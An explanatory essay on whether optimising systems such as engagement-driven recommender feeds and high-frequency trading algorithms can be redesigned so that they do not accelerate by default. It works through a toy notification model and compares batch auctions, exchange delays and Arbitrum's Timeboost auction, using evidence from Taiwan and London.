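# Whether optimising AI systems can be redesigned so that they do not default to acceleration

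## What acceleration means in an optimising system

An optimising system searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. Route planners and chess programs do this, and few people would associate them with acceleration. People are more likely to associate it with trading algorithms and recommender systems. Trading algorithms buy and sell on financial exchanges, and their owners compete to react first. Recommender systems choose what people see on social media, and companies train them to increase the time people spend there. In both cases, the pressure to go faster or grow larger can seem inherent to the system. Whether engineers, exchanges or lawmakers can redesign these systems so that they do not accelerate by default depends on what acceleration means in each case and where the pressure comes from.

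On a modern electronic exchange, a computer processes each order the instant it arrives (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*), and orders at the same price are filled in order of arrival. This arrangement, called continuous trading, rewards being early. A trading algorithm watches prices and news and sends or cancels orders in response. Its owner can profit by reacting to public news slightly before others can change their prices, which economists call latency arbitrage. Firms that profit from the gap between their standing offers to buy and sell also need speed, because a slow firm cannot withdraw an outdated offer in time.

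A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. An engagement-driven feed ranks items by how much engagement the platform predicts from the user, rather than putting the newest first. Engagement means any response the platform can count, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes such a feed on one large video platform. The system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It scores these using features of the video, circumstances such as the season and the time of day, and a numerical profile of the user's tastes inferred from past behaviour. Then it sends the 10 to 20 highest-ranked videos to the user's device. The platform's income depends on how much people use the app, so total engagement is the company's central business metric.

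### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

An optimiser, in the ordinary sense, is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on a given measure, called its objective. Researchers differ over what internal process this requires. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word for a system that runs the search internally, against an objective that it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a looser definition that includes any algorithm one can naturally interpret as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly.

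The difference matters for trading. The fastest firms now use specialised chips that respond in tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to Global Trading's trade press article *The need for speed*. A chip that sends an order whenever a certain price moves may be more like the bottle cap than the chess program. The firm's engineers do the searching when they look for a faster chip, and changing the chip's instructions would not stop that search. A feed ranker is an optimiser, or nearly one, under either definition, because it scores millions of candidates and keeps the best. The company that runs it is also searching for a better ranker.

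The objective a system optimises is seldom what anyone cares about. People want a feed to be worth their time, but engineers cannot measure that directly, so they use a measurable stand-in, or proxy. YouTube's main proxy was clicks until about 2011–12, when the company moved to watch time and session length. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one explanation, that counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was a better sign that viewers had found a video worth finishing. Researchers have still not settled whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) notes that video platforms also optimise for long viewing to raise advertising revenue. Engagement may be a rather good proxy for that revenue, so a company can have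 a sound commercial reason to keep a measure that serves its users badly.

An objective is bounded if it stops rewarding more of something past a certain point. Filling a bath is a bounded objective, while maximising total viewing time is unbounded because another minute always adds to the total. The user's day has only 24 hours, but the objective doesn't include that limit.

### Speed, growth and escalation

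People use "acceleration" to mean at least three things: speed (faster reaction), growth (an increase in a measured quantity) and escalation (increases that themselves get larger). An app that sends 10 notifications this week, 11 next week and 12 the week after is growing. An app that sends 10, then 11, then 13, then 17 is escalating. A physicist would use "acceleration" only for escalation, but most complaints about markets and social media concern speed and growth.

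Trading is mainly a race for speed, and the margins have become very small. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accused competitors on the derivatives exchange Eurex of sending malformed data packets in advance so that their real orders could start sooner. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and a fourfold increase in the chance of being first. Eurex rejected the accusation. From 20 April 2026 it changed how it counts packets, but it denied that the change was a ban on the practice.

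A few nanoseconds can matter this much because the reward depends on rank. A firm that halves its reaction time gains nothing if every rival does the same, and a firm that wins the race need not trade any more than before. Nor is the race obviously one of escalation. As reaction times fell from milliseconds to microseconds to nanoseconds, each improvement saved less time than the one before it. (What each improvement cost is another matter.)

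In social media feeds, acceleration mainly means growth. Meta (2025), which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, told investors that its recommendation systems had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10% in the third quarter of that year. Delivering a video a microsecond sooner would not produce such increases. The figures do not establish escalation either, which would require comparing the increases over several quarters.

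So a remedy for one kind of acceleration may do nothing about another. For example, a rule that removes the advantage of arriving first could transform a market without changing a feed.

### How many notifications to send

A toy example shows how much can depend on the objective alone. Suppose that a feed sends a user *n* notifications a day, and that the resulting viewing time is 10√*n*. Each notification adds less viewing time than the one before. One notification yields 10 units, 4 yield 20, and 9 yield 30. But total viewing time keeps rising with *n*, because the rate of gain, 5/√*n*, is always positive. An optimiser of viewing time will therefore send as many notifications as it can.

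Now suppose each notification also causes the user 2 units of annoyance, and the objective is viewing time minus annoyance, 10√*n* − 2*n*.

| Notifications sent | Viewing time | Annoyance | Viewing time minus annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 2 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 20.00 | 8 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 24.49 | 12 | 12.49 |
| 7 | 26.46 | 14 | 12.46 |
| 9 | 30.00 | 18 | 12.00 |
| 25 | 50.00 | 50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 200 | −100.00 |

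The best number of notifications is the point where the marginal gain in viewing time equals the marginal increase in annoyance. This happens when 5/√*n* = 2, so *n* = 6.25, and the best whole number is 6. The sixth notification adds 2.13 units of viewing time, which is more than the 2 units of annoyance it causes, but the seventh adds only 1.96. The optimiser is the same in both cases, but its objective has changed.

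The result is sensitive to the engineer's estimate of annoyance. If each notification causes annoyance *c*, the best *n* is 25/*c*², so an engineer who sets *c* at 1 instead of 2 will have a system that sends 25 notifications. Real systems use similar estimates. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists, among the predictions used to decide whether to send a notification, how likely the user is to respond by turning push notifications off. This proxy will probably underestimate annoyance, because it misses users who are irritated but never open the settings.

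A cap can produce the same number as a bounded objective, but it does not change what the system optimises. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a push-notification system with a daily limit for each type of user, and *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) sets out a problem in which the system maximises visits while keeping total notifications under a ceiling. If the toy feed has a cap of 6, an optimiser of viewing time will send 6, and if the cap is raised to 20, it will send 20. The optimiser that counts annoyance will send 6 under either cap. A fixed cap also cannot allow for days when someone may want far more notifications than usual, such as when they are following a breaking news story.

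Instagram uses something closer to the annoyance term, though its underlying objective is still engagement. Its models score each possible notification for relevance, largely by the chance of a click. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a layer that multiplies this score by a penalty when the notification resembles a recent one. The penalty is a product of factors (1 − *w*), one for each respect in which the two are too alike, such as author or product type, and engineers choose each weight *w* between 0 and 1. For example, a relevance score of 0.8 falls to 0.4 if the notification repeats a recent author, at a weight of 0.5, and to 0.3 if it also repeats a product type, at a weight of 0.25. The notification may then fall below the threshold for sending. Meta's engineers plan to strengthen the penalties as a user receives more notifications,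 which would bring the design even closer to the toy formula. They report that the current version reduced the number of notifications and raised the rate at which people click on them.

The toy formula wrongly assumes that more notifications always mean more viewing. Meta's analytics team sent some Facebook users fewer notifications for a year, according to the team's account quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Their use of Facebook dropped at first, then gradually recovered and ended higher than it would otherwise have been. A system that optimises viewing time over a long enough period might therefore choose a small *n*. That would spare the user some interruptions, but the system would still be pursuing growth, and doing so more effectively. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a move in this direction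 at Pinterest. To improve long-term engagement and retention, the company rewards its recommender for deeper engagement within a session and for drawing people into uses beyond their established interests, and also takes account of negative engagement.

### Where the drive could come from, and where a redesign can act

In the toy example the drive to send more came from the objective, but it could also come from the strength of the optimiser, meaning how widely it searches and how hard it pushes towards the top score. Under the viewing-time objective, an optimiser that can consider only values of *n* up to 10 sends 10 notifications, and one that can consider values up to 1,000 sends 1,000. The objective is unbounded in both cases, but only the stronger search makes the phone unusable. Under the objective that subtracts annoyance, both optimisers send 6, so the extra strength makes no difference.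 Hubinger and colleagues have a similar worry about search in machine-learning systems that become optimisers without anyone intending it. The search may lead these systems to "extremal actions" outside the scope of their intended behaviour.

Competition is another possible source, even when every objective is bounded. Suppose a second app reaches the same user. Viewing time is now 10 times the square root of the two apps' combined notifications, and the apps divide it in proportion to how many each sends. Each app still subtracts 2 units of annoyance for every notification it sends. If both send 3, the user gets 6 as before, and each app scores 6.25. But if one app sends 3, the other does best by sending 7, which raises its own score to 8.14 and cuts its rival's to 3.49. The rival then does better by sending 7 as well. Each app ends up with a score of 4.71, and the user gets 14 notifications.

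Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by pushing harder, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Aldridge describes the race between fast traders in the same way. Each firm has to pay for speed to avoid being the slow one, and once all of them have paid, competition removes the profit that the speed was meant to bring. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) argues that more competitors do not help, because they only raise the speed a firm needs to win.

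A redesign can work in four ways. It can change the objective, as the annoyance term does. It can limit the optimiser's strength, by restricting the options it considers or by having it stop short of the best one. It can change the timing, so that the system acts less often or gains nothing by acting a moment earlier. Or it can change the system's surroundings, meaning its competitors, rules and sources of income. A cap of 3 notifications limits an app's optimiser, but an app that adopts the cap alone loses viewing time to its rival. A law that imposes the cap on both apps changes their surroundings and leaves both better off than in the race.

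The places to intervene do not correspond one-to-one with the sources of acceleration. For example, an exchange can collect orders over a short interval and treat them as simultaneous. This changes only the timing, and traders want profit as much as before, but it is meant to weaken their competition over speed.

The claim that the drive is "built-in" is therefore falsifiable. In its simplest form, it predicts that an optimiser will keep expanding whatever objective it has, and the single feed that stops at 6 notifications is a toy counterexample. A more serious version rests on the argument that capable agents gather resources whatever their goal. If that is right, a bounded objective will not be enough to prevent acceleration. If competition is the main source of the drive, a bounded objective may hold for a system on its own but fail once a rival appears, as it did with the two apps. If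 the objective is the main source, changing it should slow the system down even when the optimiser is just as strong and the competition just as intense.

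## Trading in batches instead of continuously: the Taiwan Stock Exchange

The best-known proposal for ending the speed race between traders is the batch auction, which clears all the orders from a short interval together at one price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Analysts can compare the same market under both systems, but they disagree about the result.

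### Why continuous trading rewards the fastest firm

Investors who want to trade at once often deal with market makers, firms that post one price to buy a share and a slightly higher price to sell it. Market makers earn their income from the gap between the two prices, called the spread, which investors pay. Suppose a market maker offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, and public news then raises the share's value to $100.10. The offer to sell is now stale, and anyone who accepts it gains 9 cents a share at the market maker's expense.

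The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while every other fast firm that has seen the news sends an order to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, so only the first one counts. If ten firms are equally fast, one is trying to cancel and nine are trying to buy, and the order in which their messages arrive is random. Nine times in ten, one of the buyers gets in first and buys at the stale price, so the market maker's expected loss is 8.1 cents a share. With *N* equally fast firms, the probability that a buyer gets in first is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which rises as more firms join.

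Investors end up paying for this. If the market maker earns 1 cent a share from ordinary investors, it needs a little over eight trades with them to cover one such news event. If news comes more often than that, it has to widen the spread. It also has a reason to offer fewer shares, because fast traders will take everything on offer at a stale price, while only some ordinary investors want to trade large amounts.

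In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the exchange's rules for the race for speed. Latency arbitrage requires no secret information. All ten firms can learn the news at the same moment, and one of them will still make a profit, because the exchange has to process someone's order first.

Competition doesn't seem to have reduced the prize for winning this race. In an earlier version of the same paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) studied two products that track the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. When one price jumped, the other briefly lagged, and a fast trader could profit from the difference. Between 2005 and 2011 the median length of these opportunities shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, as firms spent heavily on faster connections. But the median profit per unit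 traded stayed at about 0.08 index points, so firms had to keep getting faster to earn the same profit. One company dug a nearly straight cable route between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete.

### How a batch auction works

The proposal keeps most of a modern exchange as it is. Firms can still send, change or cancel orders at any instant, but the exchange does not act on them until the end of each interval. The 2013 version of the paper suggested an interval of one second, and the 2015 version a tenth of a second. During the interval, nobody can see anyone else's new orders. At the end, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each price, and finds the price at which supply meets demand. Everyone who trades gets that price, even buyers who were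 willing to pay more. The exchange then publishes the result, carries over any unfilled orders and starts the next interval.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, give an example in Taiwan dollars. Buyers want 20 shares at NT$10.00 and another 50 at NT$9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at NT$10.00 and another 50 at NT$10.01. The auction clears at NT$10.00, and the buyers at that price get all 20 shares they wanted. Sellers offered 50 at that price, so the exchange needs a rule for dividing the sale among them. Under the batch auction proposal, orders left over from earlier intervals go first, and orders from the current interval share whatever remains in proportion to their size. If all 50 shares arrived in the current interval, each seller sells 40% of what they offered, regardless of when in the interval their order arrived.

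A firm that is 50 microseconds faster than its rival can use this lead only if the interval ends after its own message arrives and before the rival's does. If the interval lasts 100 milliseconds, the news has to fall within a particular 50-microsecond stretch near the end, which is 0.05% of the interval. A lead that would decide every race between the two firms in a continuous market therefore matters about once in 2,000 news events. The 6.4-nanosecond gain that Mosaic Finance's tests suggested on Eurex would matter about once in 16 million.

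Even when the market maker fails to cancel in time, the stale shares go to the highest bidder instead of the first to arrive. The nine firms therefore bid the price up towards $100.10, and the market maker keeps most of the 9 cents it would have lost. The firms still have reason to pay for better forecasts, and a large enough speed lead would remain valuable. A firm 50 milliseconds ahead of its rivals could use its lead half the time.

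### Measuring the race in London

How much investors could gain from such a redesign depends on how common these races are. Ordinary market data are of limited use for measuring this because they record trades and changes to standing orders but omit the messages that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange through a formal request under British financial law. Their data cover the 350 largest companies on the British market over nine weeks in autumn 2015, with timestamps accurate to a microsecond. They looked for moments when several firms tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price and some of them failed. To estimate what winning each race was worth, they compared the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

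Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of races, and much of what they won came from slower firms. In races, these six did about 80% of the trading against standing offers but had posted only about 42% of the offers taken.

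The profits from racing came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the value of all other trading, or £53 per £1 million of shares. The researchers compared this with the effective spread, which averaged just over 3 basis points. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price at which an investor trades and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. Dividing 0.53 by this spread gives their estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets.

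These data are eleven years old. The length of the races is surely out of date, since the fastest firms now respond in tens of nanoseconds, and the share of volume may have changed too. That share also depends on the definition of a race, and rises to 44% if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart are included. The 17% figure was calculated for a hypothetical market and assumes that other trading costs stay the same, though a batch auction might raise some of them. Taiwan provides a check on this because its whole market changed systems, although it moved from batch auctions to continuous trading.

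### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was already using batch auctions when Budish and colleagues proposed them in 2015 as a way to end the speed race. Between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between auctions in four steps from 25 seconds to 5, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter intervals generally made the market work better. Even the final interval was 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues proposed. The exchange was the only large stock market to rely mainly on batch auctions until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading and kept auctions only for the open and the close.

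The switch is hard to study because the COVID-19 pandemic had just thrown markets worldwide into turmoil, which by itself tends to widen spreads and increase trading. Comparing Taiwan before and after would mix the effects of the new system with those of the pandemic, so an analyst needs a second market to estimate what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch.

Indriawan and colleagues used South Korea as a comparison, which had an early outbreak and a similar public health response. They paired each of the 100 largest companies on the Taiwanese exchange with a Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility. Their main analysis leaves out February, March and April 2020 to avoid the worst of the turmoil. For the three months before and the three months after that period, they measured how much more Taiwan changed than Korea did.

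The effective spread has two parts. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, and it rises when traders trade against outdated prices. The realised spread is the remainder, which covers the market maker's other costs and its profit. After the switch, average price impact rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points and the average realised spread fell from 17.73 to 15.07, so the total rose from about 22.4 basis points to 23.5.

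Price impact rose by 81% on these raw figures, but the researchers attribute a rise of only 36.4% to the switch, after controlling for changes in Korea and for volume, volatility and trade size. By the same method, they estimate that the realised spread fell by 10.9% and the effective spread rose by 5.1%. These estimates are slightly inconsistent, because a 36.4% rise in price impact is 1.7 basis points and a 10.9% fall in the realised spread is 1.9, which together would slightly lower the effective spread. Some mismatch is expected, since the researchers estimated each figure in a separate regression on standardised data. Still, the increase in price impact looks more reliable than the modest increase in the effective spread.

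That increase came from the busier stocks. In the least-traded third of the sample, market makers lost more to price impact but accepted lower realised spreads, and investors paid about the same as before. The researchers expected a pattern like this, because heavily traded shares give fast firms more opportunities to race.

Trading volume rose by 5.8%, even though trading had become more expensive. Indriawan and colleagues think that latency arbitrage generated trades that more than replaced those of any investors who left. If so, the change in timing made trading grow as well as speed up. But they did not have data on failed messages, which Aquilina and colleagues used in London, so they could infer the races only from their likely effects.

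### Why Citadel Securities reached the opposite conclusion

Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) presents the same switch as a clear success. The firm, one of the world's largest market makers, has a commercial interest in the answer because it does much of its business at high speed on continuous markets. Its analysts compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as a comparison to allow for the pandemic's effects.

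| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese stocks | 100 largest companies | All listed stocks, with separate results for the 30 most traded |
| Comparison | Matched Korean companies | Hong Kong market |
| Periods | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | The year before and the year after 23 March 2020 |
| Cost of trading | Effective spread up 5.1% | Two-minute volatility, as a proxy for the spread, down about 5.5% |
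| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best price levels |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% relative to Korea (daily range) | Down about 18% relative to Hong Kong (two-minute) |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% relative to Korea | Up 95%, against 80% in Hong Kong |

The two analyses disagree less than they appear to. Citadel Securities gives the extra growth in volume as 15% by subtracting 80% from 95%, but a market that grows by 95% ends up only about 8% larger than one that starts at the same size and grows by 80%. That is not far from the 5.8% that Indriawan and colleagues found. The two analyses could also both be right about the number of shares on offer. Citadel Securities counted about 600,000 shares across the five best price levels before the switch and about 1.3 million afterwards, and saw little change in Hong Kong. Most of the increase was beyond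 the best price. Indriawan and colleagues measured only the shares available at the best price, and their estimate of a small fall there was statistically weak. An investor with a very large order might have benefited from the new system while one with a small order paid slightly more.

The two sides do disagree about the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. A batch auction has no quoted spread, so both had to approximate it. Indriawan and colleagues used the best buy and sell orders left unfilled after each auction. Citadel Securities used price volatility over two minutes, reasoning that short-term price changes reflect the spread. This volatility fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. The firm values the saving at NT$550 million a year, or up to NT$1.36 billion once it allows for the greater number of shares on offer.

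This proxy is poor. A figure of 0.0147% is about 1.5 basis points, while Indriawan and colleagues measured an effective spread of about 22 basis points in the largest companies, which are usually the cheapest to trade. If the proxy is too small by a factor of 15, it probably measures something other than the spread, and its fall of 0.08 basis points is weak evidence about what investors pay.

The comparison with Hong Kong is also looser than the one with Korea. Citadel Securities compared whole markets and kept the weeks of the crash in its data. It estimated an 18% fall in volatility by assuming that Taiwan's volatility would otherwise have risen by the same percentage as Hong Kong's, although it started about five times as high. The firm reports no standard errors, so readers cannot judge whether chance could explain the changes in volatility and spreads.

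Indriawan and colleagues therefore have the stronger case, with some outside support. A separate analysis of the Taiwanese switch by Riccò and Wang also found lower spreads and volume under the auctions, according to Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*. The auctions probably protected market makers from losses on stale prices and, as a result, saved investors in busy stocks a little money. The 5.1% difference is well below the 17% that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for London, but because spreads in Taiwan are much wider, it amounts to about 1.1 basis points, roughly twice the London figure.

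Taiwan's experience is a risky basis for predicting what a tenth-of-a-second auction would do in London or New York. The evidence comes from a single switch, and the exchange introduced new types of order at the same time, so continuous trading may not have caused every change. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers. That is far more than the typical London race is worth, so the tax may discourage many small races that would be profitable elsewhere.

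Speed can also help investors, depending on who has it. Indriawan and colleagues cite research by Shkilko and Sokolov, who found that American spreads fell by 2.6% when rain or snow disrupted some latency arbitrage. But they also cite a Swedish study in which spreads fell by 2.0% after market makers got faster connections, and a Japanese one in which spreads fell by 10% after the exchange itself became faster. A market maker with a faster connection can correct its prices sooner and adjust its holdings more easily. A batch auction removes some of these benefits along with the race for speed.

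### What waiting costs

A batch auction also makes everyone wait, including traders who have good reason to hurry. Orders arrive throughout the interval, so if its length is *T*, the average wait is *T*/2. That is 2.5 seconds in Taiwan's old system and 50 milliseconds in the 2015 proposal. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) multiplies this wait by the number of traders, *N*, and by their average cost of waiting per unit of time, E[*C*], to get a total loss of E[*C*] × (*T*/2) × *N*. Unfilled orders add to the loss when supply and demand are unequal at the clearing price. Some people who would have gained from trading then decide it isn't worth the trouble.

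Aldridge simulated both systems with an interval of one second. The total benefit to traders was 0.159 under batch auctions and 0.241 under continuous trading with a visible order book, in the model's own units. About 40% of potential traders took part in the auctions, compared with about 44% in the continuous market. With Taiwan's five-second interval, the benefit from auctions dropped to around 0.07.

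These figures include the drawbacks of batching but not its main intended benefit, because Aldridge does not model the race for speed. They also depend heavily on the interval between auctions. At about a tenth of a second, the auctions in the simulation did slightly better than continuous trading, because collecting orders makes it easier to match buyers with sellers. The same was true when very few traders arrived. Aldridge's argument is therefore much stronger against the system that Taiwan abandoned than against the one that Budish and colleagues proposed in 2015. Other researchers have looked for the best interval while accounting for different drawbacks, and Eibelshäuser and Smetak report one estimate of about half a second.

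Eibelshäuser and Smetak raise a different objection, which would apply even if nobody minded waiting. Budish and colleagues' argument concerns public news, but some traders have private information, so a buy order is a sign that the share is worth more. Suppose a seller has two shares, each with an expected value of 0, and each buy order that arrives raises that value by 1. One or two orders will arrive, with equal probability, and the seller can't see how many. Offering one share at 1 and the other at 2 would earn nothing on average. If one order arrives, the seller gets 1 for a share worth 1. If two arrive, both shares sell at the single price of 2, and each is worth 2.

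The seller can do better by asking 1.5 for the first share. This earns 0.5 if one order arrives and still breaks even if two do. A rival who offers a share at, say, 1.4 gains 0.4 if one order arrives but loses 0.5 if two do, because the single price is then 1.5 and the shares are worth 2 each. One would expect a rival to undercut the seller in an ordinary market, but doing so doesn't pay in the auction, so the markup remains and investors pay it.

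In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, batch auctions cost investors more than continuous trading when the market is busy and trading on private information is common relative to public news. When the reverse holds, the auctions are cheaper. Eibelshäuser and Smetak also suggest letting traders make their offers conditional on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction, which removes the markup altogether in their model.

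Timing may also become valuable again at the end of each auction. Mastrolia and Xu note in *Optimal Rebate Design* (2026) that when participants can see one another's bids, strategic traders prefer to wait until the last moment to reveal what they want. This pushes the clearing price away from the share's underlying value. An exchange can discourage waiting by closing the auction at a random time, or by using fees and rebates to reward early orders. Budish and colleagues' design instead keeps new orders hidden until the auction is over.

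### Periodic auctions in Europe

Taiwan applied batch auctions to its whole market. In Europe, traders can choose them alongside continuous trading, and they are usually called periodic auctions. An order from one trader starts the auction, which may last only a few milliseconds. These auctions grew from about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019 to 13% in April 2026, according to *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), a report from Virtu, another large electronic trading firm. In April 2026, continuous trading had 52%, other public auctions had 24%, and dark trading, in which orders are invisible until they execute, had 11%. The growth since 2019 may be smaller than it looks, because Virtu's four categories add up to 100% and seem to leave out the trades that banks and trading firms make directly with their clients.

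The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), describes the same trend in a call for evidence launched on 30 April. Between 2022 and 2025, continuous trading lost share to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading with firms that fill clients' orders from their own accounts. On the EU's regulated markets, continuous trading fell from around 35% of turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025, according to ESMA figures quoted by the investors' group Better Finance (2026). Batch auctions account for only part of the decline, so it is not simply a move away from speed.

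Some traders seem to use periodic auctions to escape the speed race. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a study of British shares by Ibikunle and Zhang, who found that batch auction volume rises when latency arbitrage does and see the auctions as a refuge for slower traders. But fast firms can still pick off stale prices in the continuous market, and market makers there still have to charge for the risk. If slower traders leave that market, market makers may also have fewer ordinary customers over whom to spread the cost.

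It is also unclear how reliable prices would remain if continuous trading kept shrinking. According to *ESMA launches call for evidence on the structure of European equity markets*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the regulator is asking, among other things, whether the decline in order-book trading is affecting how prices form, and why traders choose one trading method over another.

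## Delays, auctions for speed and trading halts

Batch auctions change how an exchange matches orders. Exchanges can also keep the continuous queue and change only how quickly orders reach it, whose orders may go ahead of others, or when trading stops. These changes are milder and easier to introduce than batch auctions, and markets already use all of them.

### IEX's 350-microsecond delay

IEX, an American stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Aldridge describes this as a response to the speed race that does not involve batching. Most of the delay comes from sending each order through about 61 kilometres of coiled optical fibre.

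Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins a race. If a market maker and nine equally fast rivals race over a stale offer on IEX, their messages come out of the coil in the order they went in, so the market maker still loses nine times in ten.

The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX updates itself. Suppose an investor asks to sell at the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges, currently $100.00. Prices elsewhere jump, and the midpoint becomes $100.10. A fast trader notices and sends IEX an order to buy at the old midpoint. If that order enters the coil 50 microseconds after the jump, it comes out 400 microseconds after the jump. IEX receives other exchanges' prices without the delay, so if it needs 200 microseconds to learn of the jump and reprice the investor's order, it finishes before the fast trader's order arrives, and the investor doesn't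 need to react quickly to be protected.

In 2020 IEX added a similar defence for orders that traders display publicly. These orders move to a safer price when a formula predicts that the market is about to shift. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, approved the change. Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in 2022.

The evidence on trading costs is thin. IEX started as a private trading venue and became a full exchange in 2016, moving the stocks it traded across in stages. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, studied this change in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) and found that trading costs across the market did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. But IEX already had its delay as a private venue, so Hu's comparison is better evidence that other exchanges can operate alongside a delayed one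 than that the delay itself saves investors money.

### Delaying only some orders

A one-sided delay holds up orders that would trade immediately but lets market makers post and cancel offers without waiting. A market maker with a head start of a millisecond or more will nearly always win the race to cancel a stale offer. But it can also cancel when it sees someone buying the same share on another exchange, so some of the shares on offer may be withdrawn just as an investor tries to buy them.

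The Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay like this in 2015, lasting a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha gained while costs across the Canadian market rose. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada, 2018) found no effect on market-wide costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

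A delay on one exchange could plausibly make trading more expensive on others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which such a delay concentrates informed traders on the faster exchange, where market makers would then have to charge everyone more. In 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's proposal for a one-sided delay of up to 4 milliseconds on its EDGA exchange, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

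### Timeboost: selling a head start

Arbitrum is a blockchain network that executes transactions cheaply and then records them in batches on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Until April 2025 it processed transactions in order of arrival, so traders raced to exploit price gaps between its exchanges and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. Messages to Arbitrum face partly random delays, so a faster connection helps less than it would in London. Traders instead sent many copies of the same transaction and hoped that one would arrive early. They still paid a fee for each copy that failed, and the failed copies remain on the public record.

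Since 17 April 2025, Arbitrum has auctioned a head start for each minute under a rule called Timeboost. Traders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For that minute, the winner's transactions go through on arrival, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. *Buying Time* (2023) set out an early version of the scheme and predicted that traders would spend most of their resources on bids instead of speed.

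*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) models the original race as a lottery in which each copy is a ticket. If *N* traders chase an opportunity worth *V* and each copy costs *C*, each trader does best by sending (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *V*/*C* copies. With five traders, a $100 opportunity and a cost of $1 per copy, each sends 16. Together they spend $80 to win $100, and each makes an average profit of $4.

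With a head start of *T*, the auction's winner loses only if a rival's copy beats its own by more than *T*. If the winner sends *k* copies, the head start multiplies the rivals' combined chance of success by e^(−*kλT*), where 1/*λ* is the average time a copy takes to arrive. For example, if that average is 100 milliseconds and the head start is 200 milliseconds, then *λT* is 2, and with two copies the rivals' chance falls to about 2% of what it would have been. The rivals mostly give up, so the winner also needs few copies.

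Solving the model with the same five traders gives a total of about 2 copies instead of 80. But because the head start is worth nearly the whole $100, competition drives its price to about $98. Each trader's average profit falls from $4 to less than a cent. In theory, the auction nearly ends the race, and the platform collects almost all the money the traders used to spend or keep.

### What Timeboost changed

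Capponi and Zhu tested the model by counting identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other on Arbitrum and on four similar networks without such an auction. They covered the two months before the launch and the two months after. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations, and revenue from failed transactions and auctions rose by about as much. Their separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that repeated transactions fell by between 36% and 44%, depending on the controls used. Because only Arbitrum introduced the auction, another event there that spring could have distorted these figures, but their direction matches the theory.

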